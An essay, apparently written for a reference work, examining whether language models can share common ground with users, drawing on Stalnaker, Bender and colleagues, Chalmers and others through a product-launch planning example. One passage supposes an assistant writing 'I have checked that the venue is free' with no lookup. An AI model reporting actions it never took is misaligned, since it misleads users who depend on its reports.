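# Whether Language Models Can Share Common Ground in Conversation

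## What common ground is, and what takes part in a chat with a language model

Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation take for granted together. Speakers rely on it all the time. For example, "She did it" is useful only to a listener who already knows who "she" is and what "it" is. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term in lectures in 1967, and the concept is now a standard tool of pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Whether a language model can be a party to common ground is a newer question. Language models are the trained networks that produce the text of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and that text often reads as if its source shared assumptions with the user.

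Bart Geurts opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) with an example. Betty is coming to town the next day, and she either emails Fred and Barney separately, in the same words, or sends one email to both. Either way, both men learn that she is coming. After the separate emails, neither knows that the other has heard, so they only happen to have the same information. After the joint email, the news is common ground between them, and Fred can ask Barney "When does she get in?" and expect an answer. After the separate emails, he would have to explain who "she" was, and might wonder whether Betty wanted Barney to know at all.

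A remark can create common ground without telling anyone anything new about its subject. Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), describe a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, everyone knows that everyone knows. In another example, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown and says that it was his fault. The guest already knew that, and her glare had shown the waiter that she knew. She learned from his apology that he knew it too.

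### Common belief, level by level

The usual way to make this exact is to stack beliefs. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, takes common belief as the model for common ground and defines it by a series of conditions. For a group of people and a proposition *p*:

- Level 1: everyone in the group believes *p*.
- Level 2: everyone believes that everyone believes *p*.
- Level 3: everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone believes *p*.

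The series then continues without end. A group reaches level *n* + 1 when everyone in it believes that the group has reached level *n*. Betty's separate emails get Fred and Barney only to level 1. The levels above it consist of higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone believes. Many authors call the whole series "mutual belief", which can be confusing because Vanderschraaf and Sillari use "mutual knowledge" for the bottom level alone. Belief works better than knowledge here because common ground can be false, as when two people together take it for granted that Napoleon was Greek.

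The endless series of beliefs seems like more than anyone could hold. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, calculates in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that for two people the first four levels unpack into 30 propositions about who believes what. For three people there are 120, and for a guide with nine tourists there are over 11,000. People do not run through such lists while they talk. Geurts answers that they do not need to, because a finite mind can represent the short sentence "everyone believes *p* at every level." He is more concerned about whether anyone actually has all the beliefs that the sentence covers. Some theorists avoid this problem by ending the series early. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, for example, stopped at level 3.

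The philosopher David Lewis proposed another solution in 1969, which starts from the event that makes something common ground. In Clark's version of Lewis's account, a proposition is common ground in a group when some basis meets three conditions: everyone has information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that they all have this information, and the basis indicates to everyone that the proposition is true. Betty's joint email is such a basis. Fred sees that it has arrived, sees Barney's address next to his own, and reads that Betty is coming. Barney sees the same. With some further assumptions about how people reason, this gives them both, as Geurts points out, *reasons* to believe each of the higher levels, without limit. People turn the first few reasons into actual beliefs and ignore the rest.

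A fair test of a machine can't require infinitely many beliefs, because that would rule out Fred and Barney along with every language model. Anyone who thinks that people have common ground and models do not must find the difference elsewhere. It may be at level 1, in whether a model believes anything, at level 2, in whether it has beliefs about its partner, or outside belief altogether.

Stalnaker also separates common belief from what a speaker *presupposes*, which is roughly what that speaker takes to be common belief. Speakers can be wrong about this. For example, if Alice looks at the baby girl in Bob's arms and asks "how old is he?", she presupposes that the baby is a boy, which Bob knows is false, so the two are no longer working from the same common ground. In Stalnaker's logic, a proposition is common belief only if every member of the group believes that it is. A user who takes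 it for granted that they and an assistant now agree on a date therefore has a presupposition, which can be sincere but mistaken, because common ground also depends on what is true of the assistant.

Theorists have defined common ground in terms of belief, acceptance or commitment. On the belief view, it consists of what the parties believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. Stalnaker ends with a broader view that starts from acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some purpose, such as to argue a point, whether or not one believes it. A rival view starts from commitments. If one party has a commitment to another, the other may hold them to it. When Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", it becomes common ground between them that he has committed himself to feeding it, whatever his state of mind.

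On any of these views, words can be understood without common ground. Geurts imagines a reader who picks up an anonymous pamphlet two years after someone wrote it. The reader understands it. But the writer didn't know who would read it and the reader doesn't know who wrote it, so it is hard to see what beliefs either could have about the other's beliefs. Geurts concludes that some communication probably works without common ground in any of the usual senses. A chat with an assistant differs from the pamphlet in that the answer arrives in seconds and the user can object to it. But even if the conversation runs smoothly and the user understands every word, this does not establish that the user and the model have common ground.

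### How a chat assistant works

Suppose someone is organising a product launch with the help of an AI assistant. The user writes, "The launch is on Friday the 12th, so plan around that." The assistant answers, "Understood. I have checked that the venue is free, and I will remind you next week." A human colleague who wrote this would have accepted a premise, reported an act and made a promise. How far the same is true of the assistant depends on how such products work.

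The central component is the model, a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training. The network computes what is likely to come next in a text, and it builds an answer piece by piece by doing this repeatedly. The text it can take into account is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains to developers that the window holds the instructions, the messages so far, any documents, the results of any tools the model has used, and the answer in progress. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

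The model itself keeps nothing between messages. By default, software that connects to Claude sends the full conversation again with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. (In a version now being tested, Anthropic's servers can hold the conversation instead, until five minutes after the last request.) So when the user follows up on the launch, the model receives a transcript in which the user gave a date and the assistant answered "Understood", and it continues from there. The transcript is not necessarily a true record, because developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. A program could insert "I have checked that the venue is free" as an assistant message, and the model would continue from that text even though no model had produced it.

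A model's weights normally don't change during a chat. An older set of instructions that Anthropic published had Claude tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation". Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, treat fixed weights as the standard practice and propose a method that updates some of them while the model is in use. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers in this fast-growing line of work. In an ordinary chat, however, the user's message about Friday the 12th doesn't change the network, whereas hearing the date would slightly change a colleague. The message changes only the transcript and whatever the network computes each time it processes the transcript.

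That transcript can include text that doesn't appear on the user's screen. The operator, the company that deploys the assistant, can put instructions before the first message, in a system prompt. Anthropic does this in its own apps, partly to supply the current date, and publishes the prompts, but the user of a given product may never come across them. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, describes its system prompt this way: "Always loaded first. You never see it." Operators can also insert an instruction partway through the conversation, directly after a user's message. If an event company's instructions to its assistant included a line moving every Friday launch to the following Monday, the user would go on presupposing the 12th, and nothing on the screen would show that the assistant was working from a different date.

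Long conversations create a more ordinary mismatch. When the context window is nearly full, the app has the model summarise the conversation so far, and the summary replaces the original messages. Anthropic warns that this may drop details. If the summary left out the launch date, the user would still remember typing it and have no reason to type it again.

With stored memory, the product saves notes or past chats and feeds parts of them into later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. *Memory in ChatGPT* also says that memory does not keep every detail and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds these memories from many conversations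 at once, so that new chats "start from shared context rather than from scratch".

Dreaming also revises memories as time passes, so that a note about a trip to Singapore next July becomes, once July is over, a note about a trip that the user took. This improves restaurant recommendations, but it also changes the information the assistant works from between conversations. Stalnaker calls an event *manifest* when people recognise it together as it happens. If two people are sitting in a room and the lights go out, for example, it immediately becomes common belief that the lights have gone out. A remark in conversation normally becomes common belief in the same way, but an overnight revision of a memory does not. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them and correct it, but until they do, the revised note is more like Betty's separate emails than her joint one.

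If Clark is right, the launch date is also the kind of information an assistant has the most trouble sharing. Clark distinguishes the communal common ground of large groups, such as dentists or speakers of English, from the personal common ground of people who have been through something together. He holds that chatbots can build up only a limited amount of the personal kind because they have no biography to draw on. A saved transcript provides a record of earlier exchanges, but personal common ground may also require a party to remember, in some sense, having been there.

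In a chat with a language model, there are several candidates for the other party to the conversation. One model serves many threads at once, a thread being one continuing conversation and its accumulated text. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that providers spread the chats across several processors and can move one between machines without the user noticing. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the possibility that several models contribute to a single character in one thread. Such a character, for instance an assistant with a name and a manner, is a persona that a company trains or instructs a model to present. The operator and the developer are also involved, though the user may think of the exchange as a conversation between two. Anthropic names three "principals" whose wishes Claude has to weigh: the end user, the operator and Anthropic itself. The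 word "assistant" is neutral among the candidates for the other party, and philosophers disagree about which to choose. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for a virtual entity tied to the individual thread.

### What the launch reply would require

"Understood" is like the waiter's remark in that it adds no information about the launch. A colleague would say it to let the user know that the date has registered, so that both can build on it from now on. An assistant has part of what this requires, because the user's sentence and the word "Understood" are both in the context window and affect what the model produces next. Whether that amounts to taking the date for granted *together with the user* depends on the theory. If common ground is common belief, the assistant has to believe that the launch is on the 12th and that the user believes it too. If acceptance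 is enough, it may suffice that the assistant treats the date as fixed for the purposes of the plan and registers that the user does the same. If common ground consists of commitments, there must be something that can bear a commitment to the date, and the user must be able to hold it to that commitment.

The sentence about the venue raises a different difficulty because it concerns something outside the conversation. A model can check a venue only through some connection to the world, typically a tool that looks up a booking calendar and returns the result to the context window. But the model can also write "I have checked that the venue is free" without any lookup, because the sentence is a likely continuation, something a helpful colleague would write at that point. The user can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model checked. The user needs the statement to be true, and needs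 someone to be answerable if it is not. An assistant could keep track of the launch date correctly and still meet neither need.

The reminder depends most on what happens outside the thread. The model computes words only when a request arrives, so it will not send a reminder next week on its own. The product would have to save a note and start a new request at the right time, or the user would have to come back and ask. If the product has no such feature, the sentence will not produce a reminder, even if the date is firmly established within the thread. And if a promise binds whoever makes it, someone or something must still be bound by this one next week. It is doubtful that a thread the user has closed can be. The company that sells the assistant will still exist, but it is not obvious that the company promised anything.

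So "Can a language model share common ground?" is too coarse a question to have one answer. It is better to ask which conditions for being a party the assistant meets, and to ask this separately for the premise, the report and the promise. The conditions are having beliefs, having beliefs about its partner's beliefs, treating a premise as true, being answerable, and lasting long enough to be held to its word. The answers could easily differ. For example, an assistant might plan an entire launch around Friday the 12th without a mistake, even if no one could hold it to a promise to send a reminder.

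## The view that models only simulate common ground

If common ground consists of beliefs, the user who wrote "The launch is on Friday the 12th" shares it with the assistant only if the assistant believes that the launch is on the 12th. Several linguists and philosophers think that a language model has no beliefs or intentions. On their view, the assistant's "Understood" is the kind of text that people produce when they have common ground, and the user assumes that common ground exists because such text usually comes from people.

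### The reader supplies the missing half

The best-known argument for this comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. One of their examples is a text by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Two researchers who study extremism gave it a short prompt, and it produced a run of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, down to a career history of the group's leader. The result reads as if someone who knows the subject were answering someone who wants to learn about it. Bender and colleagues reply that such coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

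1. When people communicate, they have common ground and are mutually aware of it, they intend to convey something, and they model each other's states of mind.
2. Readers use the same abilities on any text in a language they know. Even if they have no idea who wrote it, they form a partial picture of the writer and of the common ground they have with that writer.
3. A language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
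4. If one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the implicit meaning that the other side finds in it is an illusion.
5. So the common ground that a reader senses behind a model's text is the reader's own construction.

Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together pieces of language according to how probably they combine, without reference to what they mean. Readers habitually look for an intention behind text, and this can do harm. Bender and colleagues recount the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police assumed that the Hebrew expressed what he meant, but the translation system had produced it without anyone intending that message.

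It is hard to deny that people read this way. The claim about what training can't produce is weaker. Conversation transcripts record people sharing thoughts, even if a network does no sharing while it learns from them. Whether it can learn a working model of a reader from those transcripts is an empirical question, and experiments on how models track a conversation partner bear on it. The argument's target has also changed since 2021. According to the LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors, now says that whole AI systems do not count as stochastic parrots. An assistant that can look up a booking calendar is one such system.

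### No warrant from the design, and no facts to share

Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, makes a more cautious claim. Nothing in the way that the chatbots of 2023 predicted text seems mysterious, and nothing in it seems to call for beliefs. Connolly therefore proposes "Conjecture A", that a chatbot's design gives no warrant for ascribing intention, belief or knowledge to it. Together with Stalnaker's account of common ground, the conjecture yields an argument:

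1. It is possible to explain how a chatbot processes and produces language without mentioning beliefs or intentions.
2. It is therefore as unwarranted to ascribe them to a chatbot as to an equation.
3. In Stalnaker's sense, common ground requires each party to have beliefs, including beliefs about the other's beliefs.
4. So nothing warrants the claim that a user and a chatbot have common ground in that sense.

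Bender and colleagues say that communicative intent is absent, while Connolly says only that we have no good reason to suppose it is there. Connolly also accepts "Conjecture B", that chatbots can sustain sophisticated conversations, and so treats the argument as a problem for theories of conversation as much as for chatbots.

Hinting, like common ground, takes both parties, so if models only simulate common ground, people may be unable to hint at things to them. When a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude asked Connolly about a film, Connolly replied, "I was delighted when the credits started rolling." The chatbot responded as if to a bad review. In Grice's theory, a speaker who hints at something in this way relies on the audience to work out what the speaker believes. If the chatbot can't suppose anything about anyone's beliefs, then Connolly didn't manage to hint at anything, however fitting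 the reply was.

Connolly sees a problem with calling the exchange an illusion. A novelist might write chapters one and four and have a model draft the others from her plot notes, in her style. If the model's text is meaningless, a reader would unknowingly move between meaningful chapters and chapters that only seem meaningful. A chat would alternate in the same way from one message to the next. Some philosophers avoid this result by treating the exchange as knowing pretence by the user.

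Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, puts the lack somewhere else, in what there is to share. Two people by a fire can see Fred in the distance. One says "he will come" and the other answers "we will set off then." They both know who "he" is because Fred is the most prominent candidate, and "then" is the time of Fred's arrival because the first remark has just made that time prominent. Each has a stock of facts about the situation and about the other's mind, ordered by prominence, and each remark updates both stocks in the same way. Hence the argument:

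1. Common ground consists of fairly stable facts, not of words, and each party holds these facts as part of a model of the world.
2. Language models have no facts and no model of the world. They have only patterns of words.
3. So they have no common ground with their users.

Worden thinks models appear to have common ground because their word patterns come from conversations between people who did have it, and because users, who readily see a mind in anything that can talk, "invent" the rest. Worden also blames the lack of common ground for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In this view, models lack the assumption, shared by people in a factual discussion, that speakers should stick to the truth.

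Worden says that, strictly speaking, only "digital electronics" happens inside a computer running a language model, so there are no beliefs in it. But Worden also wants developers to give AI systems a separate common-ground module, written as conventional software, and cites a working program as proof that this is possible. That module would be digital electronics too, so if it could hold common ground with a user, being electronic doesn't rule this out for a language model. Experiments on whether models stick to what they have said can test Worden's remaining claim, that a neural network holds no stable facts.

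Philosophers have also based the sceptical view on a more general theory of what gives words their meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its speaker has the right kinds of intention, and that language models have no such intentions. They support the first claim with an example of ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she says it because she has mistaken a cricket bat for an animal, most people would judge that she has said something false, even if all her listeners can see the cricket bat. So her intention determines what she said. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, arguing that even the variety of English someone is speaking, which affects the meaning of "There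 is something in the boot", depends on the speaker's intentions.

The assistant's statement "The venue is free" is ambiguous in this way, since it can mean that nobody has booked the venue or that it costs nothing. A colleague who said it would have meant one or the other. If the model meant neither, there is no fact about which of them the assistant stated, and so no definite proposition for the user and the assistant to take for granted together. Hattangadi and Schoubye allow, however, that speakers can borrow a meaning by deferring to someone else's use of a word, and they set aside the case in which a model's output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. When the assistant writes the launch date, "Friday the 12th", in its plan, it repeats the user's phrase, and the user's intention may determine which month is meant. So even on this argument the date could have a definite content in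 both halves of the conversation, though the assistant would still lack any attitude towards that content.

### Does prediction exclude belief?

Connolly's conjecture and Worden's remark about electronics both draw a conclusion about the mind from a description of the machinery. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the crudest form of this inference the "just an X" fallacy. A language model does predict text, but it doesn't follow that it *just* predicts text, any more than Michael Jordan's being a basketball player means that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it is also a treasure.

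A more careful sceptic could add that prediction explains everything a model does, leaving nothing for beliefs to explain. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, the sceptic has conceded that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved that models have no beliefs, but it is less effective against Connolly, who asks what reason there is to ascribe beliefs to them.

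Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France can observe that it understands the question. From observations like this, and from assumptions about how mental capacities are connected, they argue that ChatGPT has a full set of cognitive and linguistic capacities, including beliefs and desires. They don't think its errors count much against this, because children also give irrelevant answers, and may refuse to answer because an imaginary friend told them to, yet nobody concludes that children have no minds. But Bender and colleagues would dispute that "it understands the question" is an observation rather than an interpretation of some text.

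Interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it, would remove that dispute. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of it in *Deflating Deflationism*. In the form they associate with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, a thing has a mind if its behaviour makes sense against a background of rationality and truth. In Daniel Dennett's form, ascribing beliefs to a thing is justified if it helps to predict what the thing will do. Suppose the launch assistant schedules the rehearsal for Thursday the 11th, has the invitations go out in good time, and objects when a caterer offers the 15th. Anyone who assumed that it believes the launch is on the 12th could have predicted all of this. For an interpretationist, that is much of what it takes to have the belief, whatever calculations produced the text.

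Grzankowski and colleagues start their own case from the problem of other minds rather than from interpretationism. Someone who had written to a pen pal for a lifetime would believe the pen pal had a mind, even if the two had never met, and it would be arbitrary to drop that belief only because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. They conclude that it is reasonable to attribute a mind by default, though evidence can overturn this. Of the two kinds of evidence they then examine, the one that bears on Bender and colleagues' argument is causal. Sceptics explain how a model's behaviour came about in order to undercut the explanation that it has a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues find that such arguments tend to beg the question, because a causal history rules out beliefs only if one has already assumed that nothing with that history could have them.

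They also urge caution about the other kind of evidence, which is failure on tasks that a system with the ability in question should manage. Models have been notoriously bad at counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", and never see the letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They conclude that people may ascribe to models states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as beliefs, but should be much more careful with consciousness.

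Chalmers offers a way to use the interpretationist's method without accepting the theory. A system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. This is the interpretationist's definition of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

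Few people would say that the vacuum cleaner and its owner have common ground about the layout of the flat, and this supports the sceptic. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly objects that interpretivism, another name for interpretationism, ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. The sceptic can add that a model trained on millions of human conversations will produce text that fits an interpretation in terms of beliefs whether or not it has any, so the fit is poor evidence of belief. An interpretationist will answer that there is no further fact about belief, beyond that fit, for the evidence to support. The two sides can then agree on everything the assistant does, and on every calculation inside it, and still disagree about whether it believes anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of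 this sort to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

They do agree that a belief has to last. If the assistant dropped the 12th whenever someone rephrased a question, interpreting it as believing in the 12th would not predict much. Chalmers thinks current models have a consistent enough core for many quasi-beliefs, though not in every domain.

Even if quasi-beliefs are not beliefs, they weaken the charge that the user is under an illusion. Suppose the user believes that the launch is on the 12th and that the assistant quasi-believes it, while the assistant quasi-believes that the user believes it. This falls short of common belief in Stalnaker's sense, since only the user believes anything. But the user is not mistaken about any of this, and a user who plans on that basis is not relying on an imagined partner.

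### People do not meet the infinite standard either

Another reply to the sceptic is that people would fail a test that required infinitely many beliefs. Geurts reviews defences of that standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one example, Fred tells Wilma there is beer in the fridge, and each could then reason from any level of belief to the next. Geurts answers that they would be *entitled* to all these beliefs, but people don't believe everything they are entitled to.

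Stephen Schiffer suggested in 1972 that most of the beliefs about each other's beliefs that common ground requires are implicit, in the way that an Oxford don knows his maternal grandmother was not married to Mussolini, although he has never considered it. But the don would say so at once if asked, whereas nobody would say at once that they know something at the 76th level of "I know that you know". The formal logic of belief that Stalnaker relies on implies every level, but it also implies that everyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras's theorem.

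Bach and Harnish avoid the difficulty by stopping at level 3. On their account, a speaker and a hearer mutually believe *p* if both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that this second condition holds. They accepted that people can form higher-level beliefs, since spies, or intimates who deceive each other, might agree on the first three levels and differ at the fourth. But they thought such beliefs impossible for a large group. Geurts finds the limited version coherent and partly supported by the facts, since people say things like "Barney knows that Betty knows."

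Does this help the assistant? Geurts shows how one remark can create mutual belief up to any level *n*, and his derivation carries over to the launch. Suppose the user tells a human colleague that it is on the 12th:

1. Both believe, up to level *n*, that the user believes it. (The user was sincere.)
2. Both believe, up to level *n*, that the colleague believes it. (The colleague trusted the user.)
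3. So both believe, up to level *n*, that both of them believe it.
4. Anyone who believes that they believe something does believe it. So both believe, up to level *n*, that the launch is on the 12th.

If the assistant takes the colleague's place and, as the sceptic claims, has no beliefs, the derivation fails at its first line whether *n* is three or infinity, because only the user believes anything. The sceptic can therefore give up the infinite standard without weakening the argument, since people would still reach level 3 and a model would not reach level 1.

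Armstrong (2023), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Common Ground*, goes further and removes the higher levels altogether. Armstrong's main example is baboons, which make friendly signals to particular members of their group before an encounter or after a fight. The others have to work out whom a signal is for from who is facing whom, who ranks where and who has just fought. The signal depends on, and adds to, background information that is open to the whole group. Yet researchers widely agree that baboons don't represent one another's beliefs. Children, too, seem to build common ground with adults before they can readily think about beliefs, and may need such exchanges to learn how. Even adults seldom think about each other's beliefs when they talk. A diner who points at a picture on a menu and says "I'll have this one" doesn't need to consider what the waiter believes unless the waiter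 looks puzzled.

Armstrong proposes *reciprocal responsiveness* in place of stacked beliefs. A proposition is common ground between two agents when each represents the other as an individual agent in the interaction, both accept the proposition, and both would have accepted something else if the cues around them had been different. The agents don't need beliefs about beliefs, and they can even be wrong about what their common ground is.

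This damages the sceptic's case more than the argument about infinity does. Bender and colleagues' opening premise has people modelling each other's minds as they communicate. If Armstrong is right, people often don't, so the fact that a model doesn't either would prove little. And the launch assistant seems to satisfy part of the new definition. Had the user typed "the 19th", both would have worked from the 19th. (It can fail, too. If the operator's hidden instruction moves Friday launches to Monday, the two are no longer responding to the same cues.)

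A sceptic can still reply that Armstrong's agents have minds. Armstrong says explicitly that the representations are real states of a creature's nervous system, not just an observer's convenient way of describing it. A baboon sees another baboon and remembers yesterday's fight, whereas a model receives a transcript that marks some lines as the user's, and it is open to dispute whether anything in the model represents *someone*. Armstrong's account therefore doesn't show that models have common ground. But to deny that they do, the sceptic must now show that a model doesn't represent the user as an agent at all, or doesn't even accept the date, which requires less than believing it. Showing that the model has no beliefs about the user's beliefs is no longer enough.

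### What the view implies for the launch

On the sceptical view, the assistant's "Understood" does not establish common ground with the user. The user presupposes that they now agree on the 12th, but this is false because only the user takes anything for granted. The plan that follows may still be entirely correct. Hattangadi and Schoubye consider model outputs meaningless, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. The user would still be wrong to treat the date as agreed, as they could with a colleague who had nodded.

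On this view, when a model outputs "I have checked that the venue is free", nobody has said anything, so the sentence is neither a lie nor an honest mistake. If the software did query a booking calendar, the result of the query is evidence about the venue, and the sentence adds nothing to it. The sceptic also denies that the model can promise a reminder, because a promise expresses an intention and the sceptic finds none in the model. If a reminder does arrive, it is because the product's software sent it.

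The verdict on the date is the least secure of these. It depends entirely on denying that the model believes or represents anything, and keeping to a date through a long plan is the kind of behaviour for which attributing a belief works best. The advice to check the venue is much safer because it doesn't depend on that scepticism, since even a model that really believed the venue was free might never have looked.

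## The view that accepting a premise is enough

People often talk and plan on the basis of things they do not believe. A jury presumes that the defendant is innocent, and a physics class agrees to ignore air resistance. If common ground can consist of premises like these, the sceptic's claim that a language model has no beliefs is a weaker objection. The assistant would only have to treat Friday the 12th as the launch date while it helps with the plan, without having to believe it.

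### The man with the martini

Stalnaker begins his 2002 paper by modelling common ground on common belief, but ends it with a case that doesn't fit that model. Alice and Bob are at a cocktail party, and Alice says, "The man drinking a martini is a philosopher." Bob can tell which man she means, but he knows the man is drinking Perrier. He could correct her, but she mentioned the drink only to pick the man out, so a correction would interrupt the conversation needlessly. Bob says nothing, and while they talk about the man, he treats him as the one with the martini. Bob still learns that the man is a philosopher, even though he knows Alice's description is false.

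Alice and Bob have no common belief that the man is drinking a martini, because Bob doesn't believe it. But the proposition still functions as common ground, because it identifies the man they are talking about and either of them can build on it in the next sentence.

Bob's response is a form of *accommodation*, in which something becomes common ground because one party recognises that the other already takes it to be so. Accommodation often changes what people believe. If Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob may not have known that she had a sister, but he now believes it, and what she presupposed becomes common belief. In the martini case, Bob goes along with Alice without changing his own belief.

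Stalnaker adds variations. Alice may know the drink is Perrier and say "martini" only because she thinks Bob believes it is one. Both may know it is Perrier, while each wrongly thinks the other believes it is a martini. Or both may know, and each know that the other knows, but keep saying "martini" because it is convenient, which makes it a mutually recognised pretence.

### What the definition still requires

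To *accept* a proposition, in Stalnaker's sense, is to treat it as true for some reason, and so to ignore, perhaps only for a while, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that one believes it, so belief is one kind of acceptance. People also accept things to simplify an inquiry, to prepare for a contingency or to grant a point in an argument. Stalnaker uses this broader notion to redefine common ground. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group when:

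- everyone accepts *p* for the purpose of the conversation;
- everyone believes that everyone accepts *p*;
- everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts *p*;

and so on without end. If A stands for "everyone accepts that" and B for "everyone believes that", common belief was the series B*p*, BB*p*, BBB*p* and so on. The new series is A*p*, BA*p*, BBA*p* and so on. Only the letter next to *p* has changed. The parties no longer have to believe *p*, but they still need beliefs about what they all accept.

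Stalnaker could have put acceptance at every level (A*p*, AA*p*, AAA*p*), but he decided against it because the parties must actually have the information about what they are presupposing. Alice and Bob can talk about a martini that isn't there, but if Bob only pretended to know that Alice took the man for a martini drinker, he wouldn't know whom she meant. Even a liar who wants to communicate has to believe his listeners really will share the information they need to interpret his lies.

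The definition gives a sensible result in the variation where Alice and Bob both know that the man is drinking Perrier, but each thinks the other is fooled. Both accept that he is drinking a martini. Alice thinks Bob believes this, and belief is a kind of acceptance, so she believes that he accepts it. Bob believes the same about her, and the higher levels follow in the same way. It is therefore common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although neither believes it and each is wrong about what the other believes.

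In the launch example, the assistant needs no belief about the date, but it must believe that the user accepts the 12th and that the user believes the assistant accepts it too. A sceptic who denies that models believe anything can therefore raise the same objection to these beliefs about the user. In that sense the view's name is too strong, since accepting a premise is enough only for the first clause.

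But the remaining clauses have become somewhat easier to meet. The assistant now needs a belief about whether the user *accepts* that the launch is on the 12th, rather than whether the user *believes* it, and acceptance is easier to observe than belief. A user who writes "plan around that" is plainly treating the date as fixed, even if they privately doubt it. Anyone who follows Chalmers could say that the assistant at least quasi-believes that the user accepts the date. Experiments are needed to find out whether models keep track of what users accept.

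The user has to meet the belief clauses as well. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes people who might accept that a chatbot is conscious, and reason and plan accordingly, without judging that it is. A user could likewise treat the assistant as a partner who has accepted the launch date because this is convenient, without believing that it has. The two would then have no common ground about the date, however well the assistant does its part.

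Stalnaker does allow speakers to presume something they only hope is true. Someone abroad who doesn't know the local language may ask a stranger, in English, whether there is a public toilet nearby, presuming that they both speak English. If the stranger answers, this soon becomes common belief, because the answer shows that the stranger speaks English. Some users probably approach an assistant in the same spirit, but it is less clear what the assistant's "Understood" shows.

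### What a model can do with a premise

The philosopher William Alston provides a good starting point for the case that a model can accept things. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, draws on L. Jonathan Cohen's 1992 book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* and lists six tendencies of a person who believes that *p*. The person tends to:

1. say yes when someone asks whether *p*;
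2. feel that *p* is so on considering the question;
3. believe what seems to follow from *p*;
4. use *p* as a premise;
5. be surprised to learn that *p* is false;
6. act in ways that would suit the situation if *p* were true.

Someone who accepts *p* without believing it has much the same tendencies as someone who believes it, except for the feeling. People find feeling the hardest of these to attribute to a machine, so a model is more likely to be capable of acceptance than of belief. Most of the other tendencies on the list can be observed.

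One can test a model for these tendencies by checking whether it reasons from a premise, drops the premise when told to, and keeps it separate from what it otherwise treats as true.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model asked to suppose that Paris is in another country has to accept the premise and temporarily suppress what it learned in training. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 counterfactual questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", to six frontier models of the time. Another model checked each answer for sound causal steps and faithfulness to the premise. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored about 65 out of 100.

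That result looks poor mostly for reasons other than drift from the premise. Wang and colleagues sorted the weak answers, those that scored below 60, by type of failure. Drift affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, and 38.8% for the two models that drifted most. Gaps in the chain of causes were more common than drift for every model. Drift is most likely to appear in weak answers, so its rate across all answers should be lower. A launch date is also a much easier premise to maintain than a world without smartphones.

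*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) defines exactly what it means to drop a premise. Let E₀ be the set of facts and rules that a model starts with, and R the items that someone withdraws. The model is left with E₁ = E₀ \ R, and the right answers are then those that follow from E₁. Withdrawing a claim therefore differs from denying it, because withdrawal removes the claim without adding its negation.

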